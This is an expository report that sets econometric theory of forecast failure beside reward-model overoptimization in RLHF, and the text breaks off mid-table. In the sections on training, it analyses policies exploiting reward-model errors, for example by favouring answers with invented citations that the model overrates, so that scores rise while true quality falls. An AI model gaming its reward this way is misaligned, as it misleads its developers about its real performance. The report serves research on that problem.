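# What macroeconomic forecast failure teaches about reward models under policy optimization

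## How reward models and macroeconomic forecasts are built and used

A reward model scores a language model's answers according to how much people would like them. Developers fit it to records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Economists fit a macroeconomic forecasting model to past figures for output, inflation or unemployment and use it to predict later ones. Both kinds of model can fit their data well and still go wrong in use, often because conditions differ from those that produced the data.

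Econometricians have studied this kind of failure for decades. Beginning in the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of forecast errors that sorts changes in an economy by the damage they do to a forecast. Reward models are newer, and a separate literature covers their failures.

### From human choices to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset that covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred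 the second answer. Developers collect these comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

The responses usually come from the language model before reinforcement learning, which is called the reference policy. A policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each response to a given prompt has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

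P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a one-half chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

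*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the same formula as a binary logit, a standard econometric model of how people choose between two options.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the predicted probabilities. The added constant could vary from prompt to prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Preference pairs therefore don't determine the absolute level of a score, and a score of 4 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

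The model also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Developers want the true reward, which is the actual quality of a response, but training has no direct measure of it.

### Training the policy on the score

Once they have a reward model, developers commonly freeze it and train the policy to earn higher scores from it. The basic method is the policy gradient. The policy samples responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction of the average of

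(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y a response and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives that response. The gradient term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that would make y more likely. The bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. Responses that score above the baseline b(x) become more likely, and responses that score below it become less so.

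The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled response. Subtracting it does not change the average step, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) under the policy is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. A good baseline reduces noise. Without one, if every response to a prompt scored between 90 and 100, each update would push the sampled response's probability up sharply, and the small differences between responses would become clear only after many samples.

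*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the common algorithms choose their baselines. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra model to supply one. RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the mean of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 4, their mean is 3 and their differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and 1. If the reward model had scored all four responses five points too high, those differences would be the same, and so would the policy update.

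A policy that pursues the score without restraint may drift toward responses unlike any that people compared. Developers therefore charge it for the distance it travels. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy, E is an average over the policy's own responses, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient β is the price per unit of distance. For any fixed reward model, the policy that solves this problem exactly is

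π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Small changes in β have large effects here. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and let one score a single point higher. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response about 7.4 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and a one-point mistake by the reward model is enough to drive the better response out almost entirely. The penalty limits how far the policy acts on the reward model's errors, but it does nothing to correct them.

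*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the whole procedure at a modest scale. The researchers gathered 18,891 comparisons of explanations from 1,819 people, fitted a set of Bradley-Terry reward models to them, froze the models, and trained a policy with GRPO on eight candidate explanations per text. The trained policy often pointed to signs of human authorship in AI-written texts. The preferences themselves may be partly at fault, since people can like an explanation that misleads them, and a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would still reward it. The comparison with macroeconomic forecasts concerns a different fault, in which a reward model stops predicting preferences correctly.

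### Where learned rewards are still in use

Many rewards now involve no reward model. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, advises developers to make tasks checkable where possible. A program returns the same score every time and uses very little compute, whereas a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so the guide still recommends learned rewards for it. Liu, Shi and Sun divide tasks in much the same way, assigning safety, tone and style to learned rewards.

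But the form of the learned reward is changing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the growing use of rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores and combines into one number. Other developers use generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained such a model on human preference data, on the grounds that generative models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a generative reward model in its human-feedback stage, and has another stage with automatically checked rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics.

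*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar reward models did better than generative ones at seven to eight billion parameters, but that generative models gained far more from added size. The formulas above fit scalar models most closely. A generative judge also gives scores that a policy learns to raise, so it could have similar problems, but how much of the evidence on scalar models applies to it needs to be tested.

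### How economists build a forecast

Econometricians start from the data-generating process, the actual mechanism that produces the data. For an economy, this includes the spending and hiring decisions of millions of people, the laws they live under and the methods of the statistical office. Nobody observes all of it. A forecaster writes down a much simpler model and estimates its parameters from past data, typically by choosing the values that minimize the model's errors on that data.

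The forecast origin is the date at which the data end and the forecast begins. Figures for the most recent months are often provisional, because statistical agencies publish early estimates from incomplete sources and revise them later (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, *Forecasting*, 2020). A realistic test of a forecasting model therefore uses only the figures that were available at each origin.

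Most forecasting models in economics belong to one large family, the equilibrium-correction models, in which variables return toward a fixed long-run mean. With a single variable z, the simplest version is

Δz(t) = −α · [z(t−1) − μ] + ε(t), with α between 0 and 1.

Here Δz(t) is the change in z from one period to the next, μ is the long-run mean, and ε(t) is an unpredictable shock that averages zero. When z stands above μ, the model predicts a fall equal to a fraction α of the gap. When z stands below μ, it predicts a rise. Applying the rule h times from a forecast origin T gives

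forecast of z(T+h) = μ + (1 − α)^h · [z(T) − μ].

The term (1 − α)^h shrinks toward zero as h grows, so every forecast ends up at μ wherever it starts.

Suppose the model's long-run unemployment rate is 5% and α is 0.25. If unemployment jumps to 8%, the forecasts for the next four periods are 7.25%, 6.7%, 6.3% and 5.9%. These forecasts are reasonable if the jump was temporary. If the long-run rate has moved to 8%, all four are too low, and a forecaster who starts again from 8% one period later will publish the same four numbers, which will again be too low.

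Petropoulos and colleagues count almost all regression equations as equilibrium-correction models, because most models contain a long-run mean even when nobody included one deliberately. Economists used to call the explicit versions error-correction models because they believed these captured how people correct their earlier mistakes. Hendry explains in an interview with Ericsson (2016), in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, that the name was wrong because the models correct toward an equilibrium and, after that equilibrium moves, keep correcting toward the old one.

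The British Treasury was using models of this type when the Building Societies Act of 1986 made credit easier to obtain. Households borrowed heavily and spent more than they earned for about three years. The act had shifted the long-run mean, but the models still contained the old one, so when spending was high they forecast a decline, and spending rose instead. Hendry, who co-wrote a 1978 paper that used such models, said the Treasury's poor forecasts were partly his fault.

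### Forecasts that kept returning to an old trend

The pattern appears more recently in the published forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the British government's official fiscal forecaster. Twice a year, the OBR predicts productivity (output per hour worked) five years ahead. Productivity growth slowed after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and stayed slow. Jennifer Castle and Hendry show in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* that forecast after forecast had productivity returning to its pre-2008 growth rate. Drawn on one chart, the forecasts all rise above the actual series like the spines of a hedgehog. For a series that grows over time, the fixed mean in the model is a growth rate, and here the old rate no longer held.

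Castle and Hendry measured the errors in close approximations to the OBR's productivity forecasts, using an index where early 2009 equals 100. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 3.63. A method that replaced the old trend with a smoothed estimate from recent data, using only information forecasters had at the time, reduced it to 1.21.

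Some of the OBR's errors were hard to avoid. The change of trend around 2011 was clear only in hindsight, partly because early output figures are estimates. Statisticians use rules that predate the change to fill in the returns of firms that have not yet reported. This excuse weakens with each further year of slow growth.

Other failures come from events after the forecast is made. The Economics Observatory article also cites the European Central Bank, which at the end of 2021 expected eurozone inflation to be 3.2% a year later, when it was actually 9.2%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices in the meantime, and forecasters could not have foreseen that from the 2021 data, however carefully they studied it. Hendry does not blame forecasters for missing a break that nobody foresaw, but he does hold them responsible if their forecasts keep missing in the same direction long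 after it. Econometricians call a change in the mean of the data, relative to what the model implies, a location shift. They call it forecast failure when the errors are much larger or more one-sided than the model's past record would suggest.

### Fitted in one place and used in another

A reward model is in much the same position as the OBR's forecasting model. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the reference policy, then apply it to responses from a policy that training has changed. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that good predictions under the distribution that supplied the training pairs do not guarantee good predictions under the distribution the trained policy creates. In practice, the result is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert regards overoptimization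 as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

An economic forecaster learns the outcome within months or years, but the true reward remains unknown unless someone pays for new human judgments. The reward model's scores also cause the policy to change, whereas most of the shifts that upset economic forecasts are not caused by the forecasts.

Econometrics has a detailed account of which changes ruin a fitted model, which barely matter, and which repairs are easy. Research on reward models could use this account, but no published work appears to have applied it there in full. The comparison in the following sections is therefore largely this report's own, built from results that each field reached separately. Reward models and macroeconomic forecasting models are both fitted on one distribution and used on another. The question is whether the econometric findings still hold when the shift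 comes from the policy being optimized rather than from an economy.

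## Why some breaks ruin forecasts and others barely matter

*Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) describes a forecasting record that fits poorly with the field's long-standing theory. That theory assumed that a forecaster's model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays much the same. If both assumptions held, the model that best fitted the past would usually forecast best, and large failures would be rare. But simple extrapolation tended to beat econometric systems in forecasting competitions, and a long-serving chief economic adviser at the British Treasury had seen little improvement in the accuracy of its forecasts, although its models had become much better.

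People blamed forecast failures on bad models, inaccurate data and poor estimation without showing that these faults could cause them. Clements and Hendry assumed only that every model is wrong in ways its user does not know and that economies sometimes change suddenly. They split the forecast error into one part for each thing that can go wrong, then asked whether each part averages zero.

The average matters because of the way errors add up:

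mean squared error = variance of the error + (average error)².

A fault that averages zero adds only to the variance of the forecast errors, so forecasts become less precise but the misses tend to cancel over time. A fault with a non-zero average also adds the square of that average to the mean squared error, and the forecasts keep missing in the same direction, as the Office for Budget Responsibility's productivity forecasts did.

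### Seven sources of error

The classification exists in several versions, with between seven and nine entries. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, use seven, and refer readers to Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, for the formal derivation. One variable is enough to show them all. Suppose that

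y(t) = μ + ρ · [y(t−1) − μ] + ε(t), with ρ between 0 and 1.

This is the equilibrium-correction model in another form. The slope ρ is the share of any gap from the mean μ that remains one period later. After the forecast origin T, the mean changes to μ₁ and the slope to ρ₁. The forecaster's model may have been wrong before these changes, so let μₘ and ρₘ be the values its estimates would approach with unlimited data, and μ̂ and ρ̂ the estimates from the data available. The forecaster also has only a measurement ŷ(T) of the latest figure.

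*The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2008) breaks down the forecast error for a system of many variables. If we forecast one variable one period ahead and ignore products of small errors, the parts are as follows.

| Source of error | What it adds to the error in forecasting y(T+1) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift | (1 − ρ₁)(μ₁ − μ) | Not zero |
| Slope break | (ρ₁ − ρ)(y(T) − μ) | Zero |
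| Misspecified mean | (1 − ρₘ)(μ − μₘ) | Not zero |
| Misspecified dynamics | (ρ − ρₘ)(y(T) − μ) | Zero |
| Mismeasured data at the forecast origin | −ρₘ(ŷ(T) − y(T)) | Zero if the measurement errors average zero |
| Estimation error | −(1 − ρₘ)(μ̂ − μₘ) − (ρ̂ − ρₘ)(y(T) − μₘ) | Close to zero |
| Unavoidable noise | ε(T+1) | Zero |

A location shift enters the forecast error directly, because the outcomes now centre on μ₁ while the forecasts still centre on μ. A slope break is first multiplied by y(T) − μ, the gap between the latest figure and its mean. That gap averages zero, and when it is exactly zero, the slope break has no effect on the next forecast's error.

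The same is true of misspecified dynamics, for the same reason. A forecaster who uses one past value when the economy depends on two will make larger errors than necessary, but the errors will not be systematically too high or too low.

A misspecified mean is more serious. The model may lack a trend or ignore a shift that happened inside the sample. This source of error vanishes only if the mean was constant throughout the sample, although Hendry concludes that it vanishes when the estimation method forces a model's errors on past data to average zero, as most methods do. If a series averaged 10 in the first half and 20 in the second, a model with a single mean will put it near 15. Its errors over the whole sample will average zero, but its forecasts from the end of the sample will be too low. Clements and Hendry say that this kind of mistake causes systematic bias unless the modeller corrects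 it, and that rigorous testing should find it.

Measurement error matters most at the forecast origin, because the model carries a wrong starting value forward. With a slope of 0.5, a first estimate that is 2 points too low makes the next forecast 1 point too low and the one after it half a point too low. Revisions that go up as often as down do no lasting harm. But if a statistical office's first estimates are always too low, the forecasts will be biased, and the bias can look like a location shift.

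Estimation error is usually small. In a regression with k explanatory variables and T observations, Hendry finds that uncertainty about the coefficients multiplies the error variance by about 1 + k/T. With five variables and 100 observations, the increase is 5%. High correlation among the explanatory variables does not alter this figure as long as the correlation stays the same. If it changes, the effect can be larger, and Hendry gives a case in which the error variance doubles.

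Estimated slopes in models of this type are biased in small samples, but the forecasts need not be. Hendry argues this from symmetry. When shocks are as likely to be positive as negative, every possible history has an equally likely mirror image with all the signs reversed. If the mean is zero, the estimated slope is the same in both histories and the forecast errors are exactly opposite, so they average to zero. However, if the estimate of the mean happens to be bad, it can throw off every forecast the model makes.

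The noise ε(T+1) averages zero by construction. No forecaster can remove it, so it sets the limit on forecast accuracy given the available information.

Two of the seven therefore bias forecasts directly, and measurement error can too. Clements and Hendry reason that if the modeller has correctly handled every past shift and the data at the forecast origin are sound, a non-zero average error means a new location shift has occurred. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) also identifies such shifts as a major cause of systematic failure, without assuming any particular model.

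### The same error in every period

The damage from a location shift lasts because of the way the model uses new data. Clements and Hendry write the equilibrium-correction model in terms of changes:

Δx(t) = α · [x(t−1) − μ] + ε(t).

Here α equals ρ − 1, so it is negative, whereas the previous section's formula put a minus sign in front of a positive α. Clements and Hendry's version covers many variables and includes a growth rate. The bracket can hold a combination of variables, such as the gap between spending and income.

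Suppose the long-run mean moves from μ to μ + ∇μ at the forecast origin T. The next change in x is then

Δx(T+1) = α · [x(T) − μ − ∇μ] + ε(T+1)
= α · [x(T) − μ] − α∇μ + ε(T+1).

The forecaster doesn't know about the move and predicts α · [x(T) − μ]. Subtracting this prediction from the outcome leaves an error of −α∇μ + ε(T+1), which averages −α∇μ.

A period later the forecaster has seen x(T+1) and starts again from there. The economy now produces

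Δx(T+2) = α · [x(T+1) − μ] − α∇μ + ε(T+2),

and the forecast is α · [x(T+1) − μ]. The new figure appears in both expressions and cancels, so the average error is again −α∇μ. The same steps apply in every later period. New data change the starting point of the forecast but not the mean toward which the model pulls it.

In this example, α = −0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the long-run mean moves from 10 to 20. If x was at its old mean when the shift happened, the average outcomes and average one-step forecasts are as follows.

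| Period | Outcome | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T+1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| T+2 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| T+3 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 5 |
| T+4 | 19.375 | 14.375 | 5 |
| Eventually | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The average error is 5 in each period, which is −(−0.5) × 10. The mean squared error is 5² + 1 = 26, up from 1 before the shift. The forecasts also get the direction of change wrong, as the Treasury's forecasts of spending did after 1986. When x reaches 15, the model predicts a fall to 12.5, but on average x rises to 17.5.

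Forecasts for more distant periods are worse. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, show that the average error h periods ahead is (1 − ρ₁^h)(μ₁ − μ). With the numbers above, forecasts made at T miss by an average of 5 after one period, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, approaching the full 10 as h grows.

The one-step error also depends on the size of α. If α were −0.1, the same shift in the mean would produce a one-step error of only 1, because the variable would take much longer to reach its new level. Forecasts for the distant future would still be wrong by 10. In practice, the one-step error can be large compared with ordinary changes in the data. Clements and Hendry point out that μ describes levels or gaps between levels, which can be large, whereas Δx is often a growth rate and has to be small. If the underlying growth rate also changes, the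 error grows one for one with that change.

The derivation assumes that the forecaster keeps the old parameters. Re-estimating them with new data helps, but slowly at first, because observations from before the shift still outnumber later ones. Faster repairs include intercept correction, which adds a recent error to the next forecast, and differencing, which models changes in the data so that the old mean drops out. Neither prevents errors in forecasts published before the shift.

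### When only the slope changes

A change in slope can alter an economy's behaviour a good deal without having this effect. For example, a variable with a mean of zero might follow y(t) = 0.5 · y(t−1) + ε(t), again with a noise variance of 1, until the coefficient rises to 0.8. Half of any shock then takes about three periods to disappear instead of one, and the variance of y eventually rises from 1.33 to 2.78.

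The old model continues to predict 0.5 · y(t−1), so its error is 0.3 · y(t−1) + ε(t). The error averages zero because y does. Hendry and Mizon give the variance of such an error as the squared change in the coefficient, times the variance of the variable it multiplies, plus the variance of the noise. In the first period after the change, the error variance is 0.09 × 1.33 + 1, or 1.12. As the variance of y rises to 2.78, the error variance climbs to 0.09 × 2.78 + 1, or about 1.25.

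The change in slope raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.25, while the shift in the mean raises it from 1 to 26. This difference depends partly on the sizes chosen for the two breaks. The mean moves by 10, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. If it moved by only 1, the average error would be 0.5 and the mean squared error would be 1.25, the same as for the change in slope.

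Forecasters would still notice the small location shift sooner than the slope break. The shift moves every error in the same direction, so 16 forecasts, or four years of quarterly data, are enough to put the average error two standard errors from zero. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the errors would need about 128 forecasts, or 32 years, to detect the slope break with the same confidence.

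Whether a break ruins forecasts depends on the long-run mean, not on the constant in the equation. Take y(t) = 5 + 0.5 · y(t−1) + ε(t), whose long-run mean is 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10. If the slope rises to 0.8 and the constant stays at 5, the long-run mean jumps to 25. The old model's average error is 3 in the next period and grows toward 7.5. Only the slope changed, but the result is a location shift. If the constant also falls from 5 to 2, the long-run mean remains 10, and the old model's forecasts are still right on average even though both coefficients have changed a great deal. As Hendry and Mizon put it, changes in the constant and the slope that leave the mean alone will not cause forecast failure.

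Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, used a Monte Carlo study to measure how often formal tests detect a slope break. A Monte Carlo study generates many artificial data sets from a known process and applies the same method to each. Hendry simulated 1,000 histories of an economy with two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. Each history lasted 120 periods, with one break halfway through.

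Both variables had a mean of zero throughout. The break changed the coefficients from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.50 and 0.20 in the first equation, and from −0.20 and −0.25 to 0.20 and 0.25 in the second. Three of the four changed sign, so a rise in either variable now raised the other in the next period instead of lowering it.

Hendry fitted a model of the correct form to each history and tested whether its coefficients had stayed constant. He set the test's thresholds as if the date of the break were known, which gives the test its best chance of detecting the break. In histories without a break, the test raised false alarms close to 5% of the time at the 5% level, as it should. In histories with the break, it never detected the change more than 25% of the time, although almost every relationship in the artificial economy had reversed.

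A companion study by Hendry found that shifts in the constant are easy to detect even when they are small relative to the noise. The study covers particular processes and tests, so the 25% figure is not a general limit. But it shows that a break can be large by any ordinary standard and still have little visible effect on the errors.

### Missing information

No forecaster knows everything that affects an economy, but Hendry (2005) proves in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* that missing information alone doesn't bias a forecast.

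Let I be all the information that helps to determine y, and J the part of it that the forecaster has. The outcome is y = f(I) + ν, where ν is noise. The best forecast from the smaller set, g(J), is the average of f(I) over everything the forecaster can't see. The forecast error is therefore

y − g(J) = ν + [f(I) − g(J)].

The bracket averages zero given J because g(J) is defined as the average of f(I) given J. The bracket still varies, so the forecasts are less precise than they would be with full information.

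The proof relies on g being the right average at the time of the forecast. If the unseen variables start to behave differently, the average changes, and a forecaster who uses the old one will consistently err in one direction. Hendry's breakdown of the error has separate terms for this change and for missing information.

Suppose y(t) = w(t) + ε(t), where w has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and ε is noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who doesn't know about w will find that y averages 10 and predict 10 every period. The errors will average zero, with a mean squared error of 2. A forecaster who knew w in advance would have a mean squared error of 1.

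Now suppose the mean of w rises to 15 while the relation between y and w stays the same. The forecaster who left w out makes forecasts that are too low by 5 on average, and their mean squared error rises from 2 to 27. The forecaster who included w, and knows its new values, still has a mean squared error of 1.

Something close to this happened to British models of M1, the narrow measure of money that includes cash and current accounts. According to Hendry and Mizon, the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and the rate rose from zero to near the market rate, which was about 12% a year, in roughly six quarters. People now gave up very little interest by keeping money in a current account, so they moved large sums into M1.

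Existing models measured the cost of holding money by the market rate alone, and their forecasts failed for many years after the act. Models that used the difference between the market rate and the rate on current accounts forecast well once economists had taken the change into account, and their estimated coefficients were the same before and after the act. People still responded to the cost of holding money in the same way, but that cost had changed and the older models measured it wrongly.

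The act was therefore a break for only one of the two models. Clements and Hendry point out more generally that whether a structural break occurs depends on the model as much as on the process that generates the data. If a model includes the right variable, or a term for the shift itself, its coefficients can stay constant through a change that would be a break for another model.

Including a variable improves a forecast only if the forecaster can also predict that variable. Hendry's example is the 1970s oil crisis. Inflation models without oil prices were bound to fail, but models that included them would also have failed unless they could have predicted the crisis. Afterwards, the models without oil prices continued to fit badly, while those with them still had a sound inflation equation and only their oil price equation had broken.

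Forecasts can also fail when a model includes a variable that has no real effect on the outcome but happened to move with it in the past. If that variable's mean shifts, the forecasts will shift even though the outcomes don't.

### The case for slopes and gradual change

Some econometricians think slope breaks and slow changes matter more than this classification implies. Hendry and Clements themselves cite work by James Stock and Mark Watson that documents structural change throughout macroeconomic data. Others have built models whose coefficients vary over time, because legislation, technology and habits often change gradually.

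*A Comparison Between Tests for Changes in the Adjustment Coefficients* (Barassi, Caporale and Hall, 2006) examines ways of detecting a change in α, which determines how fast variables return to their long-run relationship. One common check, which follows a set of summary statistics as the sample grows, was no use for finding such a break. Re-estimating the coefficients on a growing sample could show that something had changed but not exactly when. If the tests are this weak, their failure to find slope breaks is poor evidence that such breaks are rare.

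The effects on forecasts can also be large. Hendry and Mizon consider a slope change whose square is four times the noise variance. This multiplies the error variance by 1 + 4s², where s² is the variance of the explanatory variable. They remark that such a change can be hard to detect, which is plausible if the explanatory variable hardly moves. But with s² = 1 the error variance is five times as large, and most forecasters would notice.

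The forecast error from a slope break is proportional to the variable's distance from its mean when the break happens. If the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the variable is 10 above its mean, the next forecast will be too low by 3 on average. Breaks often come in turbulent times, when variables are likely to be far from their means, and this can make the errors larger. The errors fade as the variable returns to its mean, and in the long run the positive and negative ones cancel, but forecasts can be poor in the meantime.

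Clements and Hendry reply that none of this makes forecasts miss in the same direction for years, which is the pattern they set out to explain. A slope break can do so only if it also moves the long-run mean, and they classify that movement as a location shift. Their reply is partly true by definition, because they sort the sources of error by their effect on the average error, and a change that leaves the average alone cannot cause bias. Their empirical claim is that economists' actual forecast failures were mostly one-sided. The M1 and productivity forecasts fit this claim, but a few prominent failures cannot show how common each kind of break is.

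Clements and Hendry concentrate on breaks at or near the forecast origin, and they acknowledge that slow drift in the parameters may not fit their assumptions well. The algebra still applies to a drifting long-run mean. Suppose the mean in the earlier example, with α = −0.5, rises by 0.1 each period instead of jumping by 10. A model that keeps the old mean is off by 0.05 after one period, 0.5 after ten and 5 after a hundred. The final error is as large as the one from the sudden shift, but for the first few periods the error is far too small to see against noise with a standard deviation of 1.

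Changes in growth rates pose a similar difficulty even when they are sudden. Hendry and Mizon note that in most equations for growth, the average rate is about as large as the noise, often around 1%, so a shift of twice the noise would be enormous for a real economy. More moderate shifts can go undetected for quite a few periods, which is partly why forecasters took so long to accept the slowdown in British productivity.

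The stronger objection is that being right on average, which is what a forecaster needs from a model, is not enough for a government deciding whether to raise interest rates. The government needs to know how the economy will respond, and that depends on the slopes. In his simulation, Hendry also calculated impulse responses, which trace how a one-off change in one variable affects the others over the following periods. Most of them changed sign after the break. A model fitted to the whole sample gave answers that sometimes matched the old economy and sometimes the new one.

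A government that relied on this model could have pushed the economy in the wrong direction, even though the model's forecasts would still have been right on average. The usual tests would probably have detected no change. Hendry and Clements conclude that policy advice suffers most from the breaks that harm forecasts least.

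## How reward models lose accuracy as the policy trains

Clements and Hendry judge a forecasting model by whether its errors average zero over time. For a reward model, the corresponding average is over the policy's responses, and training changes which responses the policy produces.

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and r\*(x, y) the true reward. The reward model's error is

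e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r\*(x, y).

A policy's predicted performance is the average score of its responses, and its true performance is their average true reward. Subtracting one from the other gives

E_π[r] − E_π[r\*] = E_π[e],

where E_π is an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL penalty makes no difference here, because it takes the same amount from both sides. Predicted performance is too high by exactly the mean error under the current policy.

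A frozen reward model has the same error function e throughout training, but its mean error changes because the policy gives different responses. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with an invented citation by 0.5 and scores all other answers correctly. If 1% of the reference policy's answers contain such a citation, the mean error is 0.005, too small for most tests to detect. If training raises the share to 50%, the mean error rises to 0.25.

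Overoptimization occurs exactly when the mean error rises by more than the average score, because the change in true reward is the rise in score minus the rise in error. Here the mean error has risen by 0.245. True reward has therefore risen by 0.055 if the average score has risen by 0.30, but has fallen by 0.045 if the score has risen by only 0.20, even though the training curve still shows steady progress.

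### A bound that grows with distance

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how large the gap can become when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let w(x, y) be the frequency of a response under the policy divided by its frequency in the reward model's training data. An average under the policy is then a weighted average over the training data:

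E_π[e] = E_train[w · e].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product, and applying it here gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²].

The second factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution. The first equals √(1 + χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the variance of w over the training data. It is zero when the policy's responses follow the same distribution as the training data, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in that data.

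In the citation example, w is 50 for answers with an invented citation and about 0.5 for the rest, so √(1 + χ²) is 5.03. The root mean squared training error is 0.05, so the bound is 0.251. The actual gap is 0.25, close to the bound because all of the error is in the answers that the policy moved toward. If the reward model had instead scored half of all answers 0.05 too high and half 0.05 too low, regardless of citations, the bound would still be 0.251 but the actual gap would be zero.

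Tang and colleagues also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of two numbers, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If developers collect preferences on coding questions and then use the policy for medical advice, the number for prompts goes up even if the policy has not changed. Developers can fix that by collecting preferences on medical questions. If the number for responses is large, they need to collect comparisons of what the policy now writes.

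The bound is of little practical use for forecasting the gap because its multiplier, √(1 + χ²), grows so fast. Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimize against a reward model, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its multiplier is n / √(2n − 1), or about 22 when n is 1,000. With a training error of 0.05, the bound then allows a gap of 1.1, but rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

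Developers also cannot calculate the bound for a real system. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the training error is not normally observable, because it depends on the true reward and annotators only compare responses. The error also includes any constant that the reward model adds to every score, although such a constant has no effect on the policy. A policy can improve for a long time while the gap widens, and because the bound limits the gap's size without giving its sign, developers cannot use it to determine whether true reward is falling.

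### Wrong even with unlimited data

More preference data reduces the training error, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no amount of data from the reference policy would solve the problem.

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training such a model leads to a compromise, with errors on some responses in exchange for accuracy on others. The best compromise depends on how common each kind of response is. With unlimited data from the reference policy, training produces the best compromise for that policy.

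Call those parameters θ₀. After training has changed the policy to π, some other parameters θ_π would predict preferences between the new responses at least as well. If L_π is the prediction loss on pairs of responses from π, then

L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ_π),

and Ackermann and colleagues expect equality only at the first step of training, before the policy has moved. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it does not approach the right answer as the data grow without limit. Here θ₀ is an inconsistent estimate of θ_π, and the policy gradient is generally inconsistent too, because the training algorithm calculates it from the reward model's scores.

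A one-variable example shows why the argument depends on both misspecification and a moving policy. Let x measure how detailed an answer is, and suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is 2x − x²/2, so more detail raises it until x reaches 2 and lowers it after that. The reward model can only fit a straight line. With unlimited data, the least-squares line is 2x − 0.5, and its errors average zero under the reference policy.

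If developers train the policy on this line with a KL penalty of β, the optimal policy keeps the variance of x at 1 and moves its mean to 2/β.

| β | Mean of x | KL divergence | Predicted gain | Mean error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
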